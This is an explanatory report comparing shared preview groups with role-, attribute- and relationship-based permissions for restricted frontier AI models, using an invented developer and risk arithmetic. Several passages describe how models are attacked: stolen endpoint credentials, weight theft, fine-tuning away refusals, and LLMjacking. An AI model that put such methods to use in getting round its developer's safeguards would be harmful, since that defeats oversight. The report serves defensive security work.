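# Access control for frontier AI models: roles and fine-grained permissions versus shared preview groups

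## What a restricted model is and who gets access to it

A restricted model is an AI model that its developer lets only approved people or organisations use. Developers restrict models they are still testing and models whose abilities they judge too dangerous for general release. In April 2026, Anthropic gave more than 40 chosen firms and institutions access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, for defensive work under the name Project Glasswing (Tech Brew, 2026). A developer can also restrict only some uses of a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model Astra would soon be available, but that advanced cybersecurity work would at first be open only to a small group of testers.

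A developer that restricts a model still has to give some people access. It can keep one list of approved people who can all use every preview model, or it can grant each person access to particular models for a stated purpose and a limited time. The second approach should limit the harm that one stolen or misused account can do, but it adds delay and administrative work. Comparing the two requires estimating how much harm the narrower grants prevent and how much delay and work they add.

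A restricted model can have users outside the company that built it, as Mythos Preview did from the day Anthropic announced it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) uses "unreleased" for models available only, or almost only, to the company that built them, and "internally deployed" for models that do privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure. A restricted model may fit both descriptions or neither.

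### What there is to have access to

Two people who both "have access" to a model may be able to do very different things with it. The most complete form of access is a copy of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model without the developer. Training a large model takes many teams, and according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), this means many people inside a company may be able to access the weights.

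Most users reach a model only through an inference endpoint, the network address where a running model accepts requests and returns answers. The weights stay on the servers of the developer or of a cloud company that runs the model for it. For one restricted model, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, publishes the form of the address, the model's identifier and a few lines of sample code for sending it a question in *Claude Mythos Preview*. Anyone can read these, so the model is protected by a check on the account behind each request rather than by a secret address. Microsoft's cloud catalogue lists the same model under *Claude Mythos Preview (gated research preview)* (2026), so access to one restricted model can run through several companies' account systems.

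In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) explains the difference between a model's weights and its endpoint by treating the model as both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use. Access to the tool is like a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building and that the owner can cancel. Nobody can take back information once it is out, and anyone who receives it can pass it on.

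A developer can therefore cut off an attacker who steals the credentials for an endpoint, but not one who copies the weights. Once the developer revokes the credentials, later requests fail, and the attacker keeps only the answers he has already collected. Sella Nevo, lead author of a report on weight security from the research institute RAND, explained in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* that a thief with the weights can run the model independently, beyond the developer's monitoring, and can remove its trained refusals through further training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February of that year, likewise warns that stolen weights could come without any of the usual mitigations. It also records that, as of December 2025, there were no confirmed and publicly documented thefts of weights.

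Released models normally have safeguards: training that makes the model refuse certain requests, and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. A reduced-safeguard version is a model served without some or all of these safeguards, for testing or for vetted defensive work. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to provide one. The developer can disable the classifiers or supply a "helpful-only" model, which was never trained to avoid harmful answers. Testers want such versions because safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. A thief would want access to those hidden capabilities too, and the paper gives the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack.

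A developer can also let users fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on data they choose, without giving them the weights. Evaluators use fine-tuning to elicit harmful behaviour that ordinary prompts don't reveal. It can also make the model less likely to refuse requests, so a person who can freely fine-tune a safeguarded model can end up with something close to a reduced-safeguard version, unless classifiers still screen its outputs.

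Deeper access of this sort brings a user closer to possessing the model. Some evaluators see log-probabilities, the model's numerical scores for possible next words, from which a skilled user can work out the model's size and parts of its design. Charnock and colleagues think an evaluator with full access to a model's internal signals might recover some of the weights, but that the risk is lower if the developer serves this access through its own interface.

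The logs record who connected, what they asked and what the model answered. Anyone who can read the logs of a reduced-safeguard version can therefore see its answers without sending it a question. Charnock and colleagues warn that full transcripts of evaluations may contain hazardous details about pathogens or weaknesses in the safeguards.

### Who asks for access

In security engineering, a principal is any person, program or AI agent that requests access to a system. The principals at a frontier developer differ in what they need and in how much control the developer has over them.

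Employees are the most obvious group with access. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an internal model may be available to the whole company or only to select teams, chosen for instance by expertise, security clearance or seniority. Access can be risky even when it is limited to staff. In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

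Contractors do similar work but work for another employer, which may do its own hiring and manage its own computers. Fortune (2026) reported that outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview in part because one of them was a third-party contractor.

Outside evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities, often before release. They may need deeper access than most employees, but for a much shorter time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, while Charnock and colleagues found that the external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Evaluators need their accounts only until the work ends, and Charnock and colleagues point to companies in other industries that give auditors temporary accounts that expire automatically.

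Preview customers want the model for their own work and normally get it with the safeguards on. However, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that some early-access partners, like the company's cyber evaluators, get reduced safeguards so that they can do defensive work.

Programs also need access, and a service account is an identity that belongs to a program, such as a script that runs the same test questions every night. OpenAI's *Manage service accounts with Terraform*, a guide for customers who set up accounts through configuration files, defines it as a nonhuman identity owned by a project. These accounts are easy to overlook because nobody signs in with them by hand. When Anthropic described how it had hardened its security in 2026, it said it had cut the number of both human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights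 or customer data. Standing access is permission that stays active even when nobody is using it.

AI agents, programs in which a model chooses its own steps towards a goal, are the newest principals and the hardest to fit into an access system. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) want access systems to tell agents apart from humans and to link each agent to the person it acts for. They leave open how to grant an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. An agent that works with its user's credentials can reach everything the user can, including models that have nothing to do with the task.

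### How a system decides

Authentication is checking who a principal is. An employee who enters her password and a code from her phone has authenticated. Authorization is deciding what an identified principal may do. When the employee asks for a particular preview model, the system looks up whether she may use it. NIST's glossary entry for *authorization* collects several official definitions, which fall roughly into two senses: a privilege that somebody has granted, and the act of checking a particular request. A system can grant a privilege once and never check it again, or it can make a new decision for each request.

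A thief who signs in with an employee's stolen password has got past authentication but not authorization. The system treats him as the employee, so he can do whatever her existing permissions allow, and nothing more.

Administrators usually set permissions through groups and roles rather than person by person. A group is a list of principals, such as everyone in a data science team, and a role is a bundle of permissions. OpenAI's guide *Manage permissions in the OpenAI platform* gives the example of a "Model Tester" role, which lets its holder see which models exist, send them requests and run evaluations. When an administrator assigns the role to a group, every member gets those permissions. The guide is written for customers who manage their own staff, so it isn't evidence of how OpenAI controls access to its own previews.

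A user with several roles has every permission that any of those roles grants. Adding a role never removes permissions, so a narrow role does not restrict someone who also belongs to a very broad group.

An API key is a code that a program sends with each request to show whose request it is. API stands for application programming interface, the channel through which one program uses another. The nightly test script, for example, sends its key with every question. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* warns that anyone who takes an exposed key can make requests in the owner's name, and it recommends using keys that expire and replacing keys regularly. A key can also have its own limits. On OpenAI's platform, these limits can narrow the permissions of the account behind the key but cannot widen them, so a script that runs under an account with broad permissions can still use a key with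 narrower ones.

### One shared group or narrower grants

A shared tech-preview group is one membership list that gives everyone on it the same access to all preview models. No public document shows a named developer running its previews this way, and no developer has published reasons for doing so. It is best treated as a design pattern that any organisation can end up with when it has several unreleased products and a growing number of people who want to try them.

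A shared preview group still has clear advantages. A new tester needs one approval and can start work that day. When the developer adds a new model to the group, everyone in it can use the model at once without making new requests. Many people trying a model in many ways will find faults that a small team misses. *AI Behind Closed Doors* notes that a staged public release has a similar benefit, since it lets a company learn from what users do and adjust the safeguards. Keeping only one list up to date is also convenient and helps security, because when a person leaves, the administrator removes one name and no forgotten permission remains elsewhere in the system.

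The alternative to a shared preview group is to grant permissions by role, model, purpose and time. The simplest form is role-based access control, which attaches permissions to job roles and gives them to whoever holds the role. A stricter form is fine-grained authorization, in which the system decides whether to allow each request based on the principal (the user or program making it), the model, the action, the purpose and the time. Access-control theory has formal models of both. Their aim is least privilege, which means giving each principal only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them.

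How broad an arrangement is depends on how many models each grant opens, for which actions and for how long, much more than on whether it is called a role or a group. A company could define a "preview user" role that opens every preview model and give it to everyone who asks, which would recreate the shared group. It could also keep groups but make them narrow, with a separate list for each model. OpenAI's business version of ChatGPT lets customers manage access to models group by group, and OpenAI's *Managing groups and group managers in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* cautions that editing a role shared by several groups changes the permissions of all of them.

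### An invented developer

To illustrate the difference in scope, suppose a developer has six preview models and one shared tech-preview group with 400 members: 250 employees, 90 contractors from one vendor, and 60 testers at customer companies. Members need an average of 1.5 models each for their work. The sixth model is a reduced-safeguard version, and 25 members need it.

These figures are hypothetical round numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and are not an estimate of how any actual developer is organised. Every member of the group can use all six models, so a contractor hired to check one model's answers in French can also send requests to the version without its filters, as can anyone who steals the contractor's password.

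## How access-control theory distinguishes groups, roles and fine-grained permissions

With a shared preview group, the system checks only whether a person is on the list. The main models in access-control theory differ in which facts an access decision can depend on and who can change those facts.

### The access matrix

Since the early 1970s, computer scientists have described who may use what with a table called the access matrix. In Lampson's *Protection* (1971), each row of the table is a domain, meaning a context with its own set of powers, such as a user or a running program. Each column is a protected object, and each cell lists access attributes such as "read" or "write". When a program tries to read a file, the part of the system that handles files checks the cell where the program's row meets the file's column and refuses the request if "read" isn't there.

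In an access matrix for restricted models, the rows are principals, the columns are models, and a cell might hold "query", "fine-tune" or "read logs". The invented developer's matrix has 400 rows and six columns. All 2,400 cells have the same contents under the shared group, but most would be empty under narrower grants. The group's members include Dana, who tests the reduced-safeguard version (Model 6), and Luc, the contractor who checks French answers from Model 2.

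| | Model 2, shared group | Model 6, shared group | Model 2, narrower grants | Model 6, narrower grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | query | query | nothing | query |
| Luc | query | query | query | nothing |

Because real matrices are mostly empty, systems rarely store the whole matrix. Lampson described storing it by rows, so that each domain holds a set of capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets for particular objects, or by columns, so that each object has an access control list of who may use it and how.

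The choice between access control lists and tickets matters most when the developer wants to withdraw access. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) points out that removing a user's name from an access control list blocks all of that user's future attempts. With tickets, each copy grants access again, and the basic design has no way to revoke it. An API key is like a ticket because anyone who presents it gets in, but the provider can usually look the key up and cancel it.

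Lampson's model also has rules for changing the matrix. The owner of an object can add any attribute for any domain. A domain that isn't the owner can pass on an attribute only if the attribute carries a mark called the copy flag. Lampson added the flag because without it, nobody could prevent a faulty subordinate program from giving access away. He acknowledged that a domain that controls another still can't stop a third party from granting access to the controlled domain. In an AI company, Luc's manager could limit what she gives Luc, but couldn't stop the owner of Model 6 from giving him access.

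### Principles for filling in the matrix

The matrix can represent both careless and careful policies. For advice on what to put in its cells, security engineers still consult Saltzer and Schroeder, who listed eight design principles and presented them as warnings rather than absolute rules.

The best-known principle is least privilege, the aim behind narrower grants. Saltzer and Schroeder supported it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. They also noted that it leaves investigators with fewer suspects when someone misuses a privilege. If answers from Model 6 leaked, the invented developer would have to check 25 accounts under narrower grants, compared with 400 under the shared group.

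Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a user has no access until someone grants it. A shared preview group reverses this for every new model, since attaching the model to the group gives 400 people access before anyone has considered whether they need it. Saltzer and Schroeder also observed that a design mistake in a system based on a list of permissions usually locks out someone who should get in, and that person complains, while a mistake in one based on a list of exclusions usually lets in someone who shouldn't, and nobody may notice.

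Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, including during recovery and maintenance. People can often reach a model by several routes, such as a chat page, a programming interface and a server that engineers use for tests. A developer that checks permissions only on the chat page leaves the other routes unchecked. Under this principle, systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check are also suspect, because the user's permissions may have changed since.

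The principle of open design is that security should depend on something easy to protect and replace, such as a key or password, rather than on attackers' ignorance of how the system works. This rules out relying on a secret address to protect an unreleased model, because anyone who learns or guesses the address can use the model, and the developer can't make them forget it.

Separation of privilege requires two keys, held by different people, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat the protection. Saltzer and Schroeder compared it to a bank's safe-deposit boxes. For Model 6, one person could request access and another could approve it.

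Some of the principles favour the shared group. Economy of mechanism means keeping a design small and simple enough to inspect, and few designs are simpler than one list with one check. Psychological acceptability means making controls easy for people to use correctly. Both are serious arguments against a system with hundreds of special rules. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) argues that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of security work, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". A company can therefore adopt narrow permissions and still have rules that nobody fully understands or an access route that nobody checks.

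### Roles

*Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) explains that a role differs from a group because it brings together a set of users and a set of permissions. Its example is the Unix operating system, where two files list the members of every group, but finding out what a group can do generally means searching the whole file system, because permissions are attached to individual files and directories.

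Sandhu and colleagues suggested two tests for whether something is a role. Its permissions should be about as easy to find as its members, and only a few people should control both. A shared preview group could easily fail both tests. For example, an administrator can list a group's 400 members at once, but if each product team attaches its own models to the group, she has to ask every team what those members can access.

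Role-based access control, or RBAC, has a standard mathematical form. According to NIST, researchers merged two earlier models in 2000, and the result became an American national standard in 2004. The version in Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001), *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, starts with sets of users, roles, operations and objects. A permission (a member of the set PRMS) is an approval to perform an operation on one or more objects, such as querying Model 6. Two relations connect these sets:

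```
UA ⊆ USERS × ROLES
PA ⊆ PRMS × ROLES
```

The user assignment (UA) is a set of user-role pairs, such as (Dana, Model 6 tester). The permission assignment (PA) is a set of permission-role pairs, such as (query Model 6, Model 6 tester). A user can have many roles and a role can have many users, and the same holds for permissions and roles.

Users exercise their permissions in sessions. When Dana signs in, she opens a session and activates some or all of her roles. Her permissions in session *s* are the union of the permissions of the active roles:

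```
perms(s) = { p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some role r active in s }
```

When she makes a request, a function called CheckAccess determines whether the operation and the object match a permission in that set.

Sessions let a person keep a powerful role switched off until she needs it. If Dana does her ordinary work without activating the tester role, a mistake in one of her scripts can't send anything to Model 6. Sessions protect less well against someone who has stolen Dana's credentials, because users in the basic model choose which of their roles to activate, and the thief could switch on the tester role.

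Sandhu and colleagues built their models in layers. RBAC0 is the base just described. RBAC1 adds hierarchies, in which a senior role inherits the permissions of the roles below it. For example, a project supervisor inherits the permissions of both the test engineers and the programmers. Inheritance saves an administrator from entering the same permission many times, but it can also give senior people access they don't need. A research director at the top of the invented developer's hierarchy would inherit permission to query Model 6 even if she had never tested a model. To prevent this, Sandhu and colleagues use private roles, whose permissions no senior role inherits.

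RBAC2 adds constraints, and RBAC3 combines constraints with hierarchies. The most important constraint is separation of duties, which splits a sensitive power so that nobody can use it alone. Ferraiolo and colleagues defined the static form as a pair (*rs*, *n*), where *rs* is a set of roles and *n* is at least two. No user may hold *n* or more roles from the set:

```
for every user u:  | roles assigned to u ∩ rs | < n
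```

The pair ({Model 6 tester, Model 6 approver}, 2) prevents anyone from both using the model and approving its users. A larger set allows looser rules. Ferraiolo and colleagues gave the example of a company that divides purchasing into four roles and doesn't let any employee hold three of them.

Dynamic separation of duties restricts which roles a user can have active at the same time. In their example, an employee may be both a cashier and a cashier supervisor, but she must drop the cashier role, and so close her cash drawer, before approving corrections to a drawer. An engineer could have one role for changing Model 6's filters and another for querying it, but be unable to activate both at once. This reduces mistakes and makes some kinds of fraud harder. It gives less protection against a thief who has the engineer's password, since he can use one role and then the other.

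### The shared group as a single role

Nothing in RBAC forces an organisation to use it well. Sandhu and colleagues warned that a security officer could set up roles in a way that violates least privilege and separation of duties. The shared tech-preview group is the extreme case. Suppose USERS contains the group's 400 members and PRMS contains every permission on the six preview models:

```
ROLES = { preview }
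UA = USERS × { preview }
PA = PRMS × { preview }
```

Whenever the preview role is active, perms(*s*) equals PRMS, so every member can do everything. The definitions still hold, but they are much less useful. A member can't open a session with only some of the preview permissions, because the only role contains them all. Separation of duties is also impossible, because it requires at least two roles to keep separate.

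Saltzer and Schroeder compared information that shares one protection boundary to diamonds in a vault, where anyone with the combination can take any of them. The shared group similarly gives every member access to all six models. Replacing it with six roles, one for each model, would be enough to keep Luc from using Model 6 and would require no more advanced technology than the group did.

### Attributes and relationships

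Roles work well when people with the same job need the same access for a long time. Access to a preview model often depends on facts that change faster, such as which evaluation someone is working on and when it ends. Attribute-based access control, or ABAC, can use these facts directly. In a guide for US federal agencies, Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) defined it as a method that decides by comparing attributes of the subject, the object, the requested operation and sometimes the environment with a policy. Written as a function, it is:

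```
decision = f(subject, object, action, environment) → permit or refuse
```

The subject is whoever makes the request, and the environment covers conditions such as the time of day. NIST's *Attribute Based Access Control* describes attributes as characteristics to which someone can assign a value, so almost any fact can serve as one. Since a person's role can be an attribute, an ABAC system can reproduce a role-based policy. It can also reproduce the shared group by permitting every request from a group member, regardless of the model, the action or the time.

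Relationship-based access control decides whether to allow a request by following links between people and things. Its best-known example is Zanzibar, the authorization system that Google described in a 2019 paper and uses for services such as Drive and YouTube. Zanzibar stores permissions as records called tuples, in the form `object#relation@user`. The tuple `model:6#tester@dana` means that Dana is a tester of Model 6. The user part can also be a set of users, so `model:6#tester@evaluation:E12#member` makes every member of evaluation E12 a tester of Model 6. To check a request, the system looks for a chain of tuples that connects the user to the object.

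This form suits products in which users share documents and folders, because access follows from links that already exist. It also suits evaluations, because when a project leader adds a tester to an evaluation, the tester gets access to all its models without a separate grant for each one.

### One policy written four ways

Suppose the invented developer wants to let the 25 assigned testers query Model 6 only for an evaluation that someone else has approved, only from a company-managed computer, and only until the evaluation ends. Dana belongs to evaluation E12, which ends on 14 March.

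With a shared group, the developer can write only a crude version:

```
permit if the user is in tech-preview
```

With roles, it can restrict the policy to the right people and keep testers apart from approvers:

```
PA: (query Model 6, M6-tester)
UA: (Dana, M6-tester) and 24 similar pairs
M6-tester has at most 25 members
static separation of duties: ({M6-tester, M6-approver}, 2)
```

Sandhu and colleagues call the limit of 25 a cardinality constraint. The core standard has no field for an end date or the kind of computer, so either an administrator has to remove Dana from the role when E12 ends or the developer has to extend the system.

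With attributes, the developer can express the whole policy as one rule:

```
permit if  the object is Model 6 and the action is query
      and  the user is assigned to the evaluation named in the request
      and  that evaluation covers Model 6
      and  someone other than the user approved it
      and  the computer is company-managed
      and  today is no later than the evaluation's end date
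```

With relationships, it needs a general rule that testers of a model may query it, together with these tuples and one like the second for each of the other testers:

```
model:6#tester@evaluation:E12#member
evaluation:E12#member@dana
```

When the evaluation ends, deleting the first tuple removes access for everyone in E12 at once. A person or program has to delete it, because a tuple in this form has no expiry date.

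On 3 March, Dana uses Model 6 from her work laptop:

1. She signs in with her password and a code from her phone, and the system authenticates her. Under the role policy, she also activates M6-tester.
2. Her test program sends a question to Model 6's endpoint. The request includes her identity, the action "query" and the evaluation number E12.
3. Before the question reaches the model, the endpoint sends these details to the authorization service.
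4. Under the role policy, the service finds M6-tester among her active roles and "query Model 6" among its permissions. Under the attribute policy, it looks up her assignment, the evaluation's approver and end date, and the status of her laptop, and finds every condition true. Under the relationship policy, it follows the first tuple from Model 6 to the members of E12 and the second from E12 to Dana. All three policies permit the request.
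5. The endpoint passes the question to the model, returns the answer and records both in the log.

The same afternoon, a thief signs in as Luc. He has Luc's password and has tricked him into reading out the code from his phone, so authentication succeeds:

1. The thief sends a question to Model 6's endpoint and names Luc's own project, E7, as the evaluation.
2. The endpoint sends the details to the authorization service, as it did for Dana.
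3. Under the role policy, the service finds that Luc's only role allows him to query Model 2. Under the attribute policy, it finds that E7 doesn't cover Model 6. Under the relationship policy, it finds no chain of tuples between Luc and Model 6. All three policies refuse the request.
4. The endpoint returns an error, and the log records an attempt by a French-language reviewer to reach the unfiltered model, which is a useful warning for the security team.

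Under the shared group, the thief gets his answer because Luc is on the list. The thief's request also looks normal in the log, since Luc had permission to make it.

Even with narrower permissions, the thief can use Model 2. If he had taken over Dana's account and laptop, he could also have used Model 6 under any of the policies until 14 March. After that, the attribute policy would block him automatically, but under the other policies he could continue until somebody removed Dana's access.

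### Who can change the permissions

A list of who has access now leaves out people who could give themselves access later. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated this with the question "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" To answer it, an investigator has to check whether O'Hara is on the file's list, then whether he can edit that list, then whether he can edit the list of people who can edit it, and so on.

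For this reason, a compromised group administrator is worse than a compromised member. Someone who steals Luc's account in the shared group can use six models until the developer notices and closes the account. Someone who steals the administrator's account can add any number of new members, and closing the stolen account doesn't remove them. The thief can also put back people the developer has removed. Everyone added to the shared group can use all six models, whereas an administrator who manages only the French reviewers' role can give people access only to Model 2.

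Saltzer and Schroeder found the same danger in what they called hierarchical control, where each administrator can change every list below him. This is useful when a key employee falls ill, because her manager can give a colleague access to her files. But the manager can also give himself access to anything in his part of the hierarchy, and nothing checks how he uses this power. Outside computing, they noted by contrast, a police officer needs a warrant to search a house and a creditor needs a court order to take money from a debtor's account.

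As a remedy, they proposed the prescript, a rule that the system applies before a permission change takes effect. The system could log who made the change, delay it by a day, wait until a second person makes the same change, or wait for a signal from one designated person. A developer could choose different prescripts for different models. Logging might be enough for Model 2, which has its filters on. For Model 6, requiring a second approver would stop a thief with one administrator's account from adding anyone, and a day's delay would give the security team time to notice an unexpected name.

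RBAC can also protect access by separating administrative roles from ordinary ones. In Sandhu and colleagues' model, only administrative roles can have the permission to change roles. If the organisation also prohibits anyone from holding both kinds of role, administrators can manage access to Model 6 without being able to use it. A thief who controls both an administrator's account and an ordinary one could still use the first to promote the second, so the separation works better when a second person must approve role changes.

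Administrators also don't all need the same powers. Sandhu and colleagues cite a NIST study of 28 organisations, which found it desirable to let some administrators add and remove members of existing roles without letting them create roles or change what the roles permit. They also describe a security officer who can add people to a role but needs a superior to remove them. For a dangerous model, it makes more sense to let anyone on duty remove a person at once and to require two people to add one. The approver should know why the tester needs the model, and an administrator who only maintains the lists may not.

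Removing someone from an access list may not end their access immediately. To save time, Saltzer and Schroeder's design copied a user's permission into fast hardware the first time she used an object, and later changes to the list didn't affect copies already in use. Any system that stores its access decisions for reuse has this problem. An automated evaluation that starts at six in the evening could keep querying Model 6 all night, even if an administrator removed its owner from the list at seven. The developer can end its access immediately and perhaps ruin the evaluation, or let it finish and accept the risk. Saltzer and Schroeder recognised the same conflict and didn't think either choice was always right.

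### The case against finer permissions

People who have managed large role-based systems often complain of role explosion. If the invented developer makes a separate role for each combination of six models, three actions and three kinds of user, it has 54 roles. If access also depends on which of ten evaluations someone is working on, it has 540 roles, more than it has people. Sandhu and colleagues wrote in 1996 that large systems can have hundreds or thousands of roles, and that managing them is a formidable task that organisations often leave to a small team.

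One reply is that most of the combinations are useless, since no customer needs to fine-tune Model 6 for an internal evaluation. Role mining uses software to find the useful ones by looking for patterns in the permissions people already have and proposing a small set of roles to match. However, it won't help much with a shared preview group. Every member has identical permissions, so the software would propose a single role containing all of them, which is the arrangement the developer wants to replace. The developer would have to start instead from records of which models people used. Those records can also mislead, because they include models that people tried out of curiosity and leave out models that they will need next month.

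Combining roles with attributes is a better answer to role explosion. A "tester" role can set the outer limit of what testers may do, and attributes such as the current evaluation can narrow it for each request. The ten evaluations then need ten entries in a project database rather than hundreds of new roles. Attributes can also decide who gets a role, an idea that goes back at least to a 2002 paper by Al-Kahtani and Sandhu listed in ORBIT Lab's bibliography. David Ferraiolo of NIST has promoted a more general solution called Next Generation Access Control, which he described to Active Cyber as a single framework that can support the existing approaches.

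Finer rules are also easier to get wrong. If whoever writes the Model 6 rule types "or" in place of one "and", everyone with a company laptop may get in. If an evaluation has no end date, the system might treat it as never ending. Attributes also make access depend on other databases, so anyone who can edit the list of project assignments can grant access to Model 6, perhaps without knowing it. It is also harder to find out who has access. Under RBAC, an administrator can list the members of M6-tester, a function that Ferraiolo and colleagues made mandatory. Under ABAC, she has to evaluate the rule for every user and every condition that might apply.

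Policy testing catches many of these errors. Before changing a rule, the developer runs the new version against a set of requests with known correct answers. For Model 6, the set would include Luc's request and a request from Dana on 15 March, both of which must fail. Tests cover only the cases someone thought of, so the requests that should fail need as much attention as those that should succeed. Writing the policy as a list of permissions with refusal as the default also helps, because a forgotten case is then more likely to lock someone out than to let someone in.

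The most damaging objection is that slow approval can lead people to share credentials. If Dana has to wait two days for approval and her evaluation is due tomorrow, a colleague who already has access may lend her an API key. The log will then show the colleague's name for everything Dana does with it, and removing Dana from M6-tester won't end her access. Sandhu and colleagues warned that separation of duties works only if each person has exactly one identity in the system, because someone with two accounts can request access with one and approve it with the other. Borrowed accounts create the same problem. If enough people borrow them, the developer will again have a shared group, but without a list of its members.

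A developer can remove much of the motive for sharing keys by approving requests for filtered models automatically and keeping the slow, two-person approval for models like Model 6. Stricter rules against sharing leave that motive in place. Expiry by default also helps, because an approver takes a smaller risk by saying yes quickly when the grant will lapse in two weeks. However, people whose work continues have to renew, and approvers who see many routine renewals may stop reading them. Longer periods for low-risk models reduce the number of renewals but leave more unused access open.

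## How far one compromised account reaches, in numbers

The blast radius of an account is everything an attacker can reach after taking it over. For Luc, the invented developer's French-language reviewer, that means six models under the shared group and one under narrower grants. For the whole membership, one simple formula gives the chance that an attacker gets into a particular model, and another gives the number of openings that stolen accounts are expected to create in a year.

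### The two formulas

Let *p* be the chance that an attacker takes over a given account within a year. The account then has a chance of 1 − *p* of getting through the year safely. If *n* accounts can reach a model, and the theft of one makes the theft of another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all of them get through is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that the attacker takes at least one is the remainder:

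```
P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

For the second formula, count one exposure for each model that a compromised account can reach, so that the theft of Luc's account under the shared group counts as six exposures. If each account can reach *m* models on average, then:

```
expected exposures = n × p × m
```

Suppose *p*, the chance that an attacker takes over a given account, is 0.5% a year, which is an assumption, not a measurement. Under the shared group, 400 accounts can reach Model 6, the reduced-safeguard version, and the chance that an attacker takes over at least one of them in a year is about 86.5% (1 − 0.995^400). If only the 25 assigned testers can reach it, the chance falls to about 11.8%. Expected exposures across all six models fall from 12 a year (400 × 0.005 × 6) to 3 (400 × 0.005 × 1.5), because each account reaches an average of 1.5 models instead of six.

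| In one year, with *p* = 0.5% | Shared group | Narrower grants |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised accounts expected | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that at least one opens Model 6 | 86.5% | 11.8% |
| Expected exposures of Model 6 | 2 | 0.125 |
| Expected exposures of all six models | 12 | 3 |

Narrower grants reduce the number of models a stolen account can open, but the developer should still expect to lose two accounts a year. Protection improves most for Model 6 because so few people need it. The other five models have 115 users each on average, and the chance that an attacker gets into a given one of them falls only to about 44%.

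The result for Model 6 depends heavily on *p*:

| *p* per year | 400 accounts | 25 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33.0% | 2.5% |
| 0.5% | 86.5% | 11.8% |
| 2% | almost 100% | 39.7% |
| 5% | almost 100% | 72.3% |

When *p* is 0.1%, an attacker is about 13 times as likely to get in under the shared group, but only 2.5 times as likely when *p* is 2%, because a probability can't exceed 100%. The number of expected exposures has no such limit, and for Model 6 it is 16 times as high under the shared group whatever *p* is. If account theft is common, expected exposures are the better measure, because the shared group's chance of at least one break-in is close to 100% and no longer reflects how many break-ins there are.

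A single value of *p* for everyone is also unrealistic, because attackers choose their targets. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, learned from a tip in May 2026 that apparently profit-seeking hackers were targeting it and might be looking for access to frontier models. The hackers tried stolen passwords, tried to phish staff and used AI agents to search for weaknesses, though METR found no sign that they reached any non-public data. The 25 testers of Model 6 would also be attractive targets because of their access. Their *p* would have to reach about 7.7%, fifteen times the assumed figure, before the chance of a break-in returned to 86.5%. It is also easier for the developer to provide stronger protection, such as physical security keys, for 25 people than for 400.

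### Access that is active eight hours a week

Just-in-time access, which a user requests for a short period and then loses automatically, shortens the time a stolen account is useful. Suppose each member has access for one eight-hour period a week. A thief who tries a stolen account at a random moment has an 8 in 168, or 1 in 21, chance of finding it active. Adding this limit to narrower grants lowers expected exposures from 3 a year to about 0.14, and the chance that an attacker gets into Model 6 from 11.8% to about 0.6%.

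Applying the same time limit to the shared group lowers the chance for Model 6 to about 9.1%, slightly lower than with narrower grants and standing access. A developer might conclude that it could keep its single list and just make access expire.

However, the thief may wait. If he can hold the account for *h* hours before anyone notices, his chance of catching an active period is:

```
(8 + h) / 168, up to a maximum of 1
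```

He has a 19% chance of succeeding if he holds the account for a day and a 48% chance if he holds it for three days. After 160 hours he is certain to succeed, so the chance of a break-in returns to 11.8% for the narrower list and 86.5% for the shared group. He doesn't have to wait if he can request activation himself and requests are approved automatically. Requiring a second person's approval makes this harder, but doesn't stop malware on Dana's laptop from using access she has legitimately activated.

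Real attackers include both kinds. @IT's *「90日間ログ保持」はもう古い* (2026) summarises the yearly report from Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins around the world. In 2025, the median time between a first break-in and the hand-over to a second criminal group was 22 seconds, compared with more than eight hours in 2022. Spies using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM remained inside networks for around 400 days. Time limits would frustrate a criminal who tries an inactive account and moves on to another victim. They would do much less against a spy, who is probably also more likely to want one particular unreleased model.

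Time limits still reduce how long a patient thief can use the model. If the developer takes three weeks to discover him, he gets 24 hours with the model instead of 504. The benefit depends on what he can do in a few hours.

### What thieves do with stolen model access

LLMjacking means running large language models on stolen access while the victim pays. Mandiant and the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) published Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* on 2 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* reports that one thief used stolen API keys to send over half a million requests in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. The whole attack would fit inside a single just-in-time access period. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) covers a case from a later Google report, in which a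 botnet, or network of hijacked computers, made millions of calls in about 24 hours before the victim revoked the credentials.

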